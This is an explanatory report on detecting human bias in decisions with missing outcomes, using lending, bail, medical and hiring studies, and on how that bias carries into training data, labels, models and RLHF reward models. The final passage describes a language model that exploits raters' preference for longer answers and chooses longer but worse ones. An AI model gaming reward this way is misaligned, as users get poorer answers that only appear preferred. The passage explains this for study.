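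Ranges like this can still answer some questions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) asks whether an organisation could replace its current algorithm with one that makes fewer errors for both of two groups without widening the gap between their approval rates. Sometimes the answer depends on the missing outcomes. But when the data show that the current algorithm is not on the best available trade-off, the researchers can construct a single replacement that does better whatever the missing outcomes were. If the organisation accepts the missing-at-random assumption, it gets one estimate of the trade-off instead of a range. The paper is a preliminary draft and contains only theory, so nobody yet knows how often real lending data would give a clear answer.

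### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Disagreement between officers helps the lender test past decisions. If applications go to officers roughly at random, strict and lenient officers receive similar applicants. The lender can then use the lenient officers' loans to see what happened to people whom the strict officers would have denied.

Suppose a lenient team approves 800 of 1,000 loan applications, while a strict team approves 700 of 1,000 similar ones, of which 91 default. The lender trains a model on other loans and uses it to remove the 100 riskiest from the lenient team's 800. The lender knows how all 700 remaining loans turned out. If 65 of them defaulted, using the model led to fewer defaults than the strict team had at the same approval rate. The approval rates have to match because a lender can reduce defaults simply by approving fewer loans.

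This comparison only tests the model as a stricter version of the lenient team. It can't show what would happen if the model approved someone whom even the lenient officers turned down.

#### Judges and bail

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and is supposed to base that decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained a model on defendants whom judges had released. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear in court. The 56.3% figure doesn't require any guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, because it covers only people the judges released.

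The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model chose whom to jail. In these figures, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These results are less certain than the finding about the riskiest 1%, because the model releases some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done.

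A judge who seems bad at predicting missed hearings may also have had another aim, such as preventing violence or avoiding jailing Black defendants at a higher rate than white ones. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities and found that every category of crime fell under the model's decisions, including violent crime, and that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. They couldn't check every aim a judge might have, such as keeping a parent at home with young children.

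Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, objects that comparing a model with all the judges together assumes that the judges share the same aims and have equally good private information, such as what they notice about a defendant in the courtroom. He tests each judge separately. He first shows that, without further assumptions, no record of decisions can prove that a judge predicted badly, because the judge could always have seen something that isn't in the file or cared about some characteristic of the defendant for its own sake.

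Rambachan makes a test possible by adding two assumptions. The first is that some facts, such as previous missed hearings, affect a judge's decision only by changing her estimate of the risk. The second is that the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so other judges' releases put a limit on how risky the people she jailed could have been. He then looks for defendants whom a judge has ranked in the wrong order. In lending, an officer might approve one kind of applicant with a default rate of 15% and deny another kind whose default rate, judging by colleagues' loans, can't be above 10%. If the two kinds differ only in facts that should matter for risk, the officer can't justify the ranking by pointing to private information.

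By this test, at least 20% of New York's judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. They reacted too little to the difference between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants. The 20% is a minimum because the test counts a judge as mistaken only when accurate predictions could not explain the judge's decisions under the two assumptions. The figure also depends on those assumptions being right. A judge who wanted to punish people for past missed hearings, whatever their present risk, could fail the test without having predicted anything wrongly.

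#### Doctors and heart attacks

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack with a model's estimate of each patient's risk. The doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and failed to test many who were predictably at high risk. The money a hospital earns from tests could explain why it tests too many people, but not why it misses the patients who most need testing. The researchers concluded that the doctors were making errors of judgement.

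Unlike the bail researchers, who couldn't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing, they could see that some of these untested patients later had heart attacks or died. They also compared shifts that tested many patients with shifts that tested few, and the results supported their conclusion. Doctors seemed to rely on too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain, which resembles the availability bias of a loan officer who remembers one spectacular default.

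The lender may find similar evidence at a credit bureau. If an applicant it denied got a mortgage elsewhere, the bureau's records will probably show whether the applicant kept up the payments. These applicants aren't typical of everyone the lender denied, because another lender approved them. A higher interest rate may also have made their loans harder to repay.

#### What can go wrong

All these comparisons fail if managers send the difficult applications to experienced officers, because those officers will then have more defaults even if their judgement is good. The lender should check that applicants' incomes, debts and credit scores are similar across officers who worked at the same branch in the same months. That check can't detect differences that aren't in the file, so the lender should also ask how the branch assigns applications.

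The test is also valid only if officers affect repayment solely by approving or denying loans. If lenient officers also offer lower interest rates, their borrowers may repay more often for that reason.

### Outcome tests and the applicants near the bar

An outcome test looks for unequal standards using only data on people who were approved. The reasoning is that if loan officers hold women to a higher standard, only the strongest female applicants will get a loan, so women who borrow should repay more often than men who borrow. The test is popular because it needs only repayment records for each group, but it can give the wrong answer even when those records are perfect.

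Suppose the lender approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to.

| | Chance of repaying among approved applicants | Average repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% for half of them, 75% for the other half | 82.5% |
| Group B | 75% for all of them | 75% |

Officers applied the same 70% threshold to both groups, but group A's borrowers repay more often because some of them were very safe applicants. These applicants would have passed almost any threshold, so they raise the group's average repayment rate whatever the threshold was. An outcome test would therefore wrongly suggest that officers were stricter with group A.

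The same flaw can hide real discrimination. If officers required an 80% chance of repaying from group B, and everyone they approved from that group had an 82.5% chance, the two averages would be identical. The lender would find nothing wrong, even though it was rejecting people from group B with a 75% chance and approving people from group A with the same chance.

The relevant measure is how often applicants right at the approval threshold repay. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) takes this idea from the economist Gary Becker, whose model implies that borderline white and borderline Black defendants will have equal rates of misconduct if judges are unbiased. Borderline cases are hard to find because the files don't identify them. Differences between lenient and strict officers also solve this problem.

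Say a strict officer approves 600 of 1,000 women and 540 repay, while a lenient officer approves 700 of 1,000 similar women and 610 repay:

repayment rate at the margin = (610 − 540) / (700 − 600) = 70%

Overall, 87% of the lenient officer's borrowers repay, but only 70% of the extra 100 women she approved do. The lender then does the same calculation for men. If only 55% of the extra men repay, officers have been holding women to a higher standard than men.

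Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used this approach in Miami and Philadelphia and found that bail judges were biased against Black defendants, and that the bias was substantially greater among inexperienced and part-time judges. They also found some evidence that judges relied on inaccurate stereotypes that exaggerated the danger of releasing Black defendants. Judges who make this mistake need better information about risk, unlike judges who simply dislike a group.

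The calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer approves, plus some others. Officers often rank applicants differently. If the lenient officer approved 150 women whom the strict one would have denied, and denied 50 whom the strict one would have approved, the lenient officer would still approve 100 more women overall, but 70% would no longer be the repayment rate of any group of women.

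Applying the same bar to everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment of equally good applicants either. Officers might rely on length of credit history, which could predict repayment less accurately for recent immigrants than for other people. They would then reject many immigrants who would have repaid. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) also include disparities of this kind, by comparing release rates for Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They attribute two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City to such unequal treatment, whatever its cause, and the rest to differences in risk.

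To do this they need the average risk of each group, including the people judges jailed. They estimate it by looking at how outcomes change from stricter to more lenient judges and extending the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. A lender could do the same. If officers who approve 60%, 70% and 80% of women see repayment rates of 90%, 87% and 84%, a straight line implies that 78% of all female applicants would repay. This estimate is uncertain because no officer approves more than 80%, and repayment might fall faster beyond that point than the line suggests. The estimate is better when some officers approve nearly everybody.

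### Using a small gold standard

Some organisations can't compare officers, perhaps because each officer handles a different county. Others, such as a company that pays people to judge whether news articles are credible, never learn an outcome. These organisations can instead create a gold standard, a small set of cases judged under the best available conditions, and use those judgements as the right answers. The lender could draw 400 applications at random, both approved and denied, and have a panel of senior officers spend an hour on each without seeing the original decision.

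The officer being tested will have handled few, if any, of those 400 applications. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024) address this in *Using machine bias to measure human bias* by training a model to imitate her. Models tend to reproduce the biases of the people they learn from, which is normally a problem, but here it lets the model stand in for the officer on applications she never saw.

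They define bias as a difference between groups in how often the decision-maker recognises a case that deserves a yes. If an officer approves 70% of creditworthy women and 90% of creditworthy men, the gap is −20 percentage points. The method estimates this gap in four steps:

1. Train a separate model for each officer, using her past decisions, to predict what she would decide.
2. Adjust the model's cutoffs for women and men. A model can add bias of its own, for instance by approving fewer women than the officer did. The cutoffs have to make the number of applicants the model approves, divided by the number the officer approved, equal the same figure, *c*, in both groups and for every officer.
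3. Run the adjusted model on the gold-standard applications, to estimate what the officer would have decided.
4. Compare those decisions with the panel's answers, calculate the gap between women and men, and divide it by *c*.

The researchers express *c* as recall divided by precision. Recall is the share of the officer's approvals that the model also approves, and precision is the share of the model's approvals that the officer also approved. Both fractions have the same numerator, the number of applications that both approved, so it cancels and *c* equals the model's approvals divided by the officer's. If *c* is 0.9 and the adjusted model approves 63% of creditworthy women and 81% of creditworthy men, the model's gap is −18 percentage points, and dividing by 0.9 gives a gap of −20 points for the officer.

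Dong and colleagues prove that this recovers the officer's true gap if the model has the right mathematical form to describe how her decisions depend on the file. Any differences between the model's predictions and her decisions are then unrelated to whether the applicant was creditworthy. This assumption would fail if the officer learned useful things from interviews and didn't write them down. The method also needs the panel's applications and the officer's to come from the same mix of cases, so it can't use a panel that reviews only complaints.

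#### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method on public data about income, credit card defaults, staff promotions and hospital readmissions. The people in the data were real, but the researchers simulated the right answers and ten decision-makers for each test. The simulated decision-makers recognised about 95% of deserving men but only between 50% and 90% of deserving women. In some tests, they ranked women correctly but applied a higher threshold to them. In others, they misread a fact about women, such as education or marital status, and so ranked them incorrectly. The gold standard had between 100 and 400 cases from each group.

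Dong and colleagues used one kind of model to simulate the right answers and another to imitate the decision-makers, so that the assumption behind their proof would not hold. Their method still matched or beat the alternatives. One alternative was to compare approval rates, which is misleading when the groups differ in how many people deserve approval. Another was to train a model on the gold standard alone, which usually has too few cases. A third was Confident Learning, a widely used technique for finding wrong labels. It assumes that errors are random among cases with the same right answer, so it isn't designed for bias against a group.

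The results are encouraging, but simulated officers are probably more consistent than real ones, who get tired and can change their minds about lending to restaurants after a bad month. A lender should first try the method on officers whose decisions it can also check directly.

A small gold standard gives unreliable estimates for small groups, however good the method. Suppose the panel reviews 100 women and 100 men and finds 20 creditworthy people in each group. If the officer approves 90% of the creditworthy men and 75% of the creditworthy women, the 15-point gap comes from three people, and chance alone could easily produce it. If the panel reviewed 400 women and 400 men, the same gap would be fairly convincing. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that standard checks apply one fixed threshold to small and large groups alike, so they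 often report violations in small groups that are essentially noise, and they miss real disparities in large groups. He recommends working out the smallest gap a check could detect in a group of a given size, which the lender should do before it pays for the panel.

The panel can also be wrong. If senior officers share the prejudice they are supposed to detect, the measured gap between the two sets of answers will be zero. Dong and colleagues warn against averaging the opinions of the people under evaluation for the same reason. It helps to hide names and addresses from the panel and to compare its answers with actual repayment on the loans that the lender granted.

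### Running an experiment

All the methods so far test decisions that people have already made. It is often simpler to give officers new cases designed for testing.

#### Matched applications

In a matched-application test, officers receive applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as the applicant's name. If the lender randomly assigns the versions to officers, a difference in approval rates beyond chance must come from that attribute. The test doesn't require knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. The experiment with Turkish loan officers used this design, with profiles that differed only in the applicant's gender.

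A famous example comes from hiring. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers responded to 9.65% of the résumés with names common among white Americans and 6.45% of those with names common among Black Americans.

A name may suggest social class as well as race, so the lender should try several names for each group. The lender also needs many decisions, because even with 400 on each version, the gap between approval rates of 90% and 85% is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Officers who suspect a test may behave better than usual. In face-to-face decisions, such as bail, researchers can't easily change just one attribute. The test also can't detect errors that affect both versions equally, such as officers being far too strict with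 everyone.

The same design can test for availability bias if the two versions of a file differ only in whether the applicant's district has had a notorious default.

#### Noise audits

A noise audit compares the judgments that several people make separately on the same cases, so it doesn't require the right answers. Mullainathan notes that in criminal justice, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. An audit measures this variation and can also show where it comes from.

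Suppose three officers estimate the chance of default for the same three applications.

| | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application X | 10% | 10% | 16% | 12% |
| Application Y | 10% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Application Z | 16% | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| Average | 12% | 16% | 20% | 16% |

The variance of the three estimates is 8 for application X, 24 for Y and 8 for Z, which averages 13.3. Some officers are generally more pessimistic than others, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call level noise. The variance of the officers' own averages (12, 16 and 20) measures this, and is 10.7, or 80% of the 13.3. The remaining 2.7 is pattern noise, which arises because officers disagree about which applications are riskier. For example, Officer 1 thinks X and Y are equally risky, while Officer 3 thinks Y and Z are.

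Level noise is easier to correct than pattern noise, because the lender can show officers how their averages compare or adjust their figures. Pattern noise means that officers weigh the evidence differently. It also weakens the comparison of lenient and strict officers, which depends on them ranking applicants in roughly the same order, so it makes sense to run an audit before making that comparison. A real audit would need dozens of applications. Some should appear twice, several weeks apart and with the names changed, to show how often officers disagree with themselves.

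If all three officers are 6 points too pessimistic, the audit won't reveal this bias. Adding gold-standard cases to the set would let the lender measure both bias and noise.

#### Lending to some of the people officers would deny

The most direct way to deal with selective labels is to create the missing outcomes. The lender could approve a random few of the applicants whom officers have just denied, then wait to see whether they repay. If borrowers repay 85% of 200 such loans when officers expected 60%, the officers have been too strict, and the lender can learn this without assuming anything about interviews or leniency. The experiment costs money, takes years for mortgages, and can hurt borrowers who lose a house they couldn't afford. Small loans to applicants who narrowly missed approval are therefore best, though the result then applies only to similar people.

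### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method | The result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reach officers almost at random, and some officers are more lenient | Compare a model with strict officers at the same approval rate | Similar cases for all officers, who affect outcomes only by approving or denying |
| The same, and the question is whether one group faces a higher bar | Compare outcomes for borderline applicants, not averages | Lenient officers approving everyone whom strict officers would |
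| Outcomes are visible later for some people who got a no | Follow them up, as in the heart-attack study | Those people resembling the rest, and the decision not changing the outcome |
| Each officer handles different cases, but a panel can judge a random sample | Imitate each officer with a model and test it on the panel's cases | An unbiased panel, enough cases per group, and files that record what officers relied on |
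| Decisions rest on written files, and one attribute is under suspicion | Matched applications | Officers not recognising the test, and the change not signalling anything else |
| Nobody knows the right answers, and officers seem inconsistent | Noise audit | Independent judgements; it can't detect a bias that everyone shares |
| Mistaken approvals are cheap and do little harm | Approve a random few of the people officers would deny | Enough loans, and time to see the outcomes |
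| None of these is possible | Calculate the range that the missing outcomes allow | No assumption about the missing outcomes, but the range may be too wide to settle anything |

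## Tracing how human bias enters data, labels and models

A lender that has measured its loan officers' errors still doesn't know which errors will end up in its software. Some average out in training, some pass through unchanged and some grow. The people who build the system may never have assessed a loan application, but they add their own errors when they choose what to predict, gather the cases, obtain the labels and decide when the model is good enough.

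| Step | What goes wrong | Likeliest bias |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Builders predict a convenient quantity and treat it as the one they care about | Overconfidence in the measure |
| Sample | Builders use cases that are at hand or that staff remember | Availability |
| Labels | The labellers' errors become the right answers | Any of the three |
| Evaluation | Builders stop checking once the results look right | Confirmation bias |

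The last column is a reasonable guess, because there is good evidence about how these errors affect a model but much less about what the builders were thinking.

### Target: predicting what is easy to measure

Many American hospitals use commercial software to find patients with complicated illnesses and offer them extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such program at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically selected those in the top 3% for the extra help.

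The software scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for the top 3% of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of the top group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

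The software didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its cost predictions would have revealed no problem. To isolate the effect of the prediction target, the researchers trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

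The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent company of the software's seller, and asked it to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it.

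Cost was a reasonable choice because it rises with illness and every insurance claim records it. The mistake was being too sure that it could stand in for illness in everyone. A lender could make the same mistake by using on-time payment in the first year, which it learns quickly, to stand in for full repayment. If some mortgages have low payments that jump after two years, the model will rate them as safe. Like Obermeyer and colleagues, the lender can check for this by comparing older cases with equal scores, to see whether one group of borrowers or type of loan had a lower rate of full repayment.

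Behaviour is the most common proxy. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues note that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Software trained only on what people watch will predict that they don't want the highbrow films. That may be correct, but the viewing data can't show whether it is.

### Sample: using the cases at hand

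Model builders often use whatever records are already in a usable form. At a lender, those might come from the branches that went digital first, during an economic boom when almost everyone could repay. Even complete records show repayment only for loans the lender granted. This is called the selective labels problem.

Availability bias enters the data when people have to recall examples from memory. Suppose a lender made 10,000 loans, 1,000 of them to restaurants, and that restaurants and other borrowers defaulted at the same 8% rate. To save time, the model's builders ask staff for the defaults they remember, then add 1,000 good loans picked at random. Staff remember 40 of the 80 restaurant defaults, because those made good stories, but only 72 of the 720 others, so restaurants look riskier than other borrowers in the data.

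| | Defaults in sample | Good loans in sample | Default rate in sample | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 40 | 100 | 28.6% | 8% |
| Other borrowers | 72 | 900 | 7.4% | 8% |

A model trained on this sample will treat restaurants as almost four times as risky as other borrowers. Every label in the sample is correct, so checking the labels won't reveal the problem. The lender could compare the share of restaurants among the sampled defaults (36%) with the share in its full records (10%), but only if it keeps those records.

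The people who label data are also a sample of the population. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites research by Santy and colleagues, who found that datasets and models for language tasks align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

Morewedge and colleagues point out that algorithms still fail even when they learn from an entire population, because what people did may differ from what they would have wanted on reflection. In their example, people save more for retirement if their employer takes contributions out of future raises rather than current pay. An algorithm trained on data from the first kind of employer would model people as liking to save, and one trained on data from the second kind would model them as disliking it.

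### Labels: people's errors become the answer

In medicine, labels that look like facts are often opinions. According to *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023), software for reading X-rays almost always learns from radiologists' diagnoses, because a record of the patient's actual condition is rarely available. Even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's judgement.

Those diagnoses contain several kinds of error. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. They may also ignore how common a condition is, or commit the gambler's fallacy by feeling that a bad X-ray is due after several clear ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that software that predicts radiologists' diagnoses automates these errors along with the expertise. They knew of no medical software that accounted for fatigue, and builders typically don't collect data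 on how many hours a radiologist had worked.

Some of these errors probably carry over into a trained model more than others. A model can reproduce an error in detail only if the error correlates with something in the model's input. If radiologists overrate a rare disease whenever a certain shadow appears, the model will learn the mistake because the shadow is in the image. The gambler's fallacy depends on the previous patients, who aren't in the input. It makes radiologists more likely to diagnose disease after clear X-rays and less likely after bad ones, so when the two are about equally common, much of the error is noise in the training labels. Fatigue is an intermediate case. If tired radiologists miss more tumours, the input doesn't show which labels came from tired radiologists, but the model will learn to find slightly fewer tumours in all patients.

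Availability bias can pass from a loan officer's decisions into a lender's model. After a spectacular default, an officer may deny more applications for only two months, but those denials remain in the records. A model trained on those records, with each applicant's county or district as an input, can keep penalising applicants from the area of the default long after the officer has returned to normal.

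The way loan officers' overconfidence enters a model depends on what they recorded. If the lender trains the model to predict the officers' stated probabilities, it will learn to assign a 95% chance of repayment to loans that are repaid 80% of the time. If the records contain only "approved" and "denied", the overconfidence appears as approved loans that a better-calibrated officer would have denied.

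Confirmation bias can change the features as well as the labels. An officer who suspects an applicant asks for more documents, so the applicant's file ends up with more small discrepancies than that of an equally honest applicant whom nobody suspected. The predictions of a model trained to predict fraud from the number of discrepancies would then partly reflect the officer's first impression.

Training a model can also expose a bias that nobody had noticed. Morewedge and colleagues describe how Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its past hiring decisions and found gender bias in the result. People had missed the bias when they looked at the decisions one at a time.

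### Quick choices make worse labels

Developers can usually train a model on several kinds of human behaviour, some more considered than others. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that quick, automatic choices contain more prejudice than considered ones, so a model trained on the quick choices will be more biased, including in ways its users would reject if they thought about it.

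They first tested this with 981 people, who chose four films from lists of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation the name of a supposed recommender, so the same film could appear to come from someone of the participant's own race and gender or from someone else. In the "rushed" condition, participants had five minutes to choose and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. In the other condition, they had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty.

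Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. Rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely to do so, compared with a selection rate of about 18% for films recommended by people outside their group. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed films recommended by a member of the person's own group 2.7 slots higher than other films, compared with about 1 slot higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

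A second experiment, with 753 white men, fits the theory less well. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 when rushed, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. The algorithms trained on their choices were still biased, by 1.9 slots with unhurried choices and 3.3 with rushed ones. Rushed data produced the more biased algorithm in both experiments, but rushed people were more biased only in the first, and that 1.7-point difference between conditions might be due to chance.

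Agan and colleagues give two reasons why an algorithm can be clearly biased when the people it learned from were not. First, people's choices of film depend on many things missing from the algorithm's data, and this variation hides a small preference for recommenders from their own group. The algorithm predicts an average for each type of film and recommender, which removes most of the variation and makes the preference easier to detect. Second, ranking films by these predictions increases the preference's effect. If people choose otherwise identical films 18.5% of the time when the recommender is from their own group and 17.8% when not, the difference is hardly noticeable, but a list sorted by those predictions puts every own-group film first.

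#### The Facebook comparison

Researchers ran a test outside the laboratory using two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends and learns from what people do as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from more deliberate choices. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over News Feed posts on all nine measures.

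The researchers then asked 662 American users to share their screens, and recorded the first 60 items in each person's News Feed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person, without knowing that the study was about race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 slots higher. The researchers also checked People You May Know with 436 of the users. They detected no such difference there and could rule out one larger than about a fifth of a slot.

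They found similar results among 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups. News Feed ranked posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 slots higher. Friend suggestions again showed no detectable bias, though with fewer people they could not rule out a difference of up to 0.84 slots.

The bias also seemed to build up in stages. Posts from their own group made up 44.7% of the ten posts that American users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten that they had liked or commented on. The last figure is based on 104 people.

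Facebook's two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people make the choices behind them, and outsiders can't see how either works. The audits therefore show that News Feed favoured people's own groups more than they said they wanted, but not that hurried scrolling was the reason. The laboratory study isolates the effect of hurry better, but its results are weaker. Together, the studies justify an easy precaution. If a lender has records of its officers' first-glance sorting of applications and of their decisions after a full review, it should train its model on the reviewed decisions and record how long each decision took.

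### Evaluation: stopping when the result looks right

A team that expects its model to work will probably examine a bad result more closely than a good one, just as the students in the capital punishment experiment found more fault with the study that contradicted them. The team might look for a bug if accuracy is 65% but not if it is 90%, although a bug can raise accuracy as easily as lower it. For example, the training data might include a field that officers fill in only after a borrower misses a payment, so the field reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

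Stopping at the first welcome result also makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a lender's model judges 80% of applications correctly, and the team hopes for 82%. Each test uses 400 new applications, so the measured accuracy will typically be off by about two percentage points by chance. A single test has roughly a 16% chance of reaching 82%. If the team makes a trivial change after each disappointing test and tests again, it has a 58% chance of reaching 82% within five tests, even though the model is no better. The team can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many tests to run and reporting all of them.

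The choice of test can also hide errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe X-ray software whose builders test it against radiologists' diagnoses of new X-rays, which has the same flaw as testing a lending model against loan officers' decisions. A builder who already trusts the target and the labels has no obvious reason to look beyond such a test, so someone else should choose at least some of the tests.

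### How a small bias becomes a large one

A model can be more biased than the people it learned from. In the simplest case, the features don't help predict the label. Suppose 53% of the labels are "positive" and 47% are "negative". The model's best estimate for every case is then a 53% chance of "positive". If it has to choose the likelier answer, it predicts "positive" every time, so the labels' 3-point lean from an even split becomes a 50-point lean in the predictions.

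The same thing happens in part when the features say something but not everything. Suppose half of a lender's difficult applications deserve a denial, and officers treat them like this:

| Type of application | Share of applications | Officers deny | Model denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks weak | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Unclear | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Looks strong | 40% | 12.5% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 53% | 60% |

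The officers disagree about the unclear applications and lean slightly towards denial. Training averages out the noise in their decisions, but the model then turns each average into a yes or no, so it consistently denies these applications. This can enlarge the bias that remains after averaging.

The cutoff causes the enlargement, so a lender can avoid some of it. If the model outputs probabilities, their average is still 53%. If the lender chooses a cutoff that reproduces the officers' overall denial rate, the total number of denials can't grow either, though the errors may fall on different people. Tenev set his cutoff that way, and his model denied Hispanic and Latino applicants at a slightly lower rate than the altered decisions it was trained on. The risk of amplification therefore depends on the design.

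#### From people to a network and back to people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from one group of people into a model and then into another group of people. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so they knew the right answer, and exactly half of the sets of 12 were more sad.

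Fifty people judged 100 arrays each and called 53% of them sad. Most of this bias came in the first quarter of the task, when they called 57% sad, compared with 52% afterwards. The researchers then trained a neural network, a kind of model that learns to recognise patterns in images, on the 5,000 judgements. It classified 65% of 300 new arrays as sad.

To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

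| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, leaning towards "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last three sets contained the same amount of bias. As the arithmetic predicts, clean labels with a 3-point bias produced no amplification, people's noisy labels produced considerable amplification, and the network trained on random labels called every array sad. This gives a lender another reason to reduce noise among its officers before using their decisions as labels. An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the network trained on people's judgements agreed with 69% of such judgements but classified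 only 66% of the arrays correctly.

In the last stage, 50 new people did the task. Working alone, they called 49.9% of the arrays sad. Then, for 300 more arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. They also learned the bias and applied it in their first answers, before seeing the network's. The share of arrays they called sad in these first answers averaged 56%, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

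Passing the judgements through people instead of a network did not have this effect. A second group saw the first group's answers and then called 55% of new arrays sad, which did not differ reliably from the original 53%. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, went from 50.6% to 51.5%, a change that could be due to chance. They also switched their answers less often, in 11% of disagreements with the other person.

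The network was more biased than the people, but participants may also have trusted it more because it was an AI. To separate these explanations, the researchers told some participants the wrong source for the answers they saw. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person ended at 55%, as did those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both the answers and their stated source mattered, and the effect was largest when participants saw the network's answers and believed they came from an AI.

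#### How far the result extends

In another experiment, people estimated how many moving dots went right, using three simple algorithms that the researchers wrote. An algorithm that overstated the number made people's own estimates more biased, and an accurate one made their estimates more accurate. The two effects were equally large, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. In a third experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that drew them as white men 85% of the time. People picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. A group who saw abstract patterns instead did not show this increase.

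Judging faces seen for half a second is very different from judging loan applications. Participants had little information and could not check the network, which probably made them more willing to learn from it. Glickman and Sharot also did not establish how long the effect lasts. But loan officers judge many applications on thin evidence and learn years later whether they were right, so the conditions for learning a model's bias could exist at a lender too. If the lender then trains its next model on those officers' decisions, the bias they learned from the deployed model can pass into the new one.

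### Preference feedback for language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters say which of two answers to the same request they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

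Most reward models rest on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap brings it closer to 100%. Turned round, the formula gives the gap that explains a given preference:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(probability of preferring A / probability of preferring B)

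Suppose raters favour the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to zero, because the raters share the bias. A language model that maximises reward will always choose the longer of the two answers. It will even choose a longer answer that is worse, if raters would favour the better one less than 60% of the time when both were equally long.

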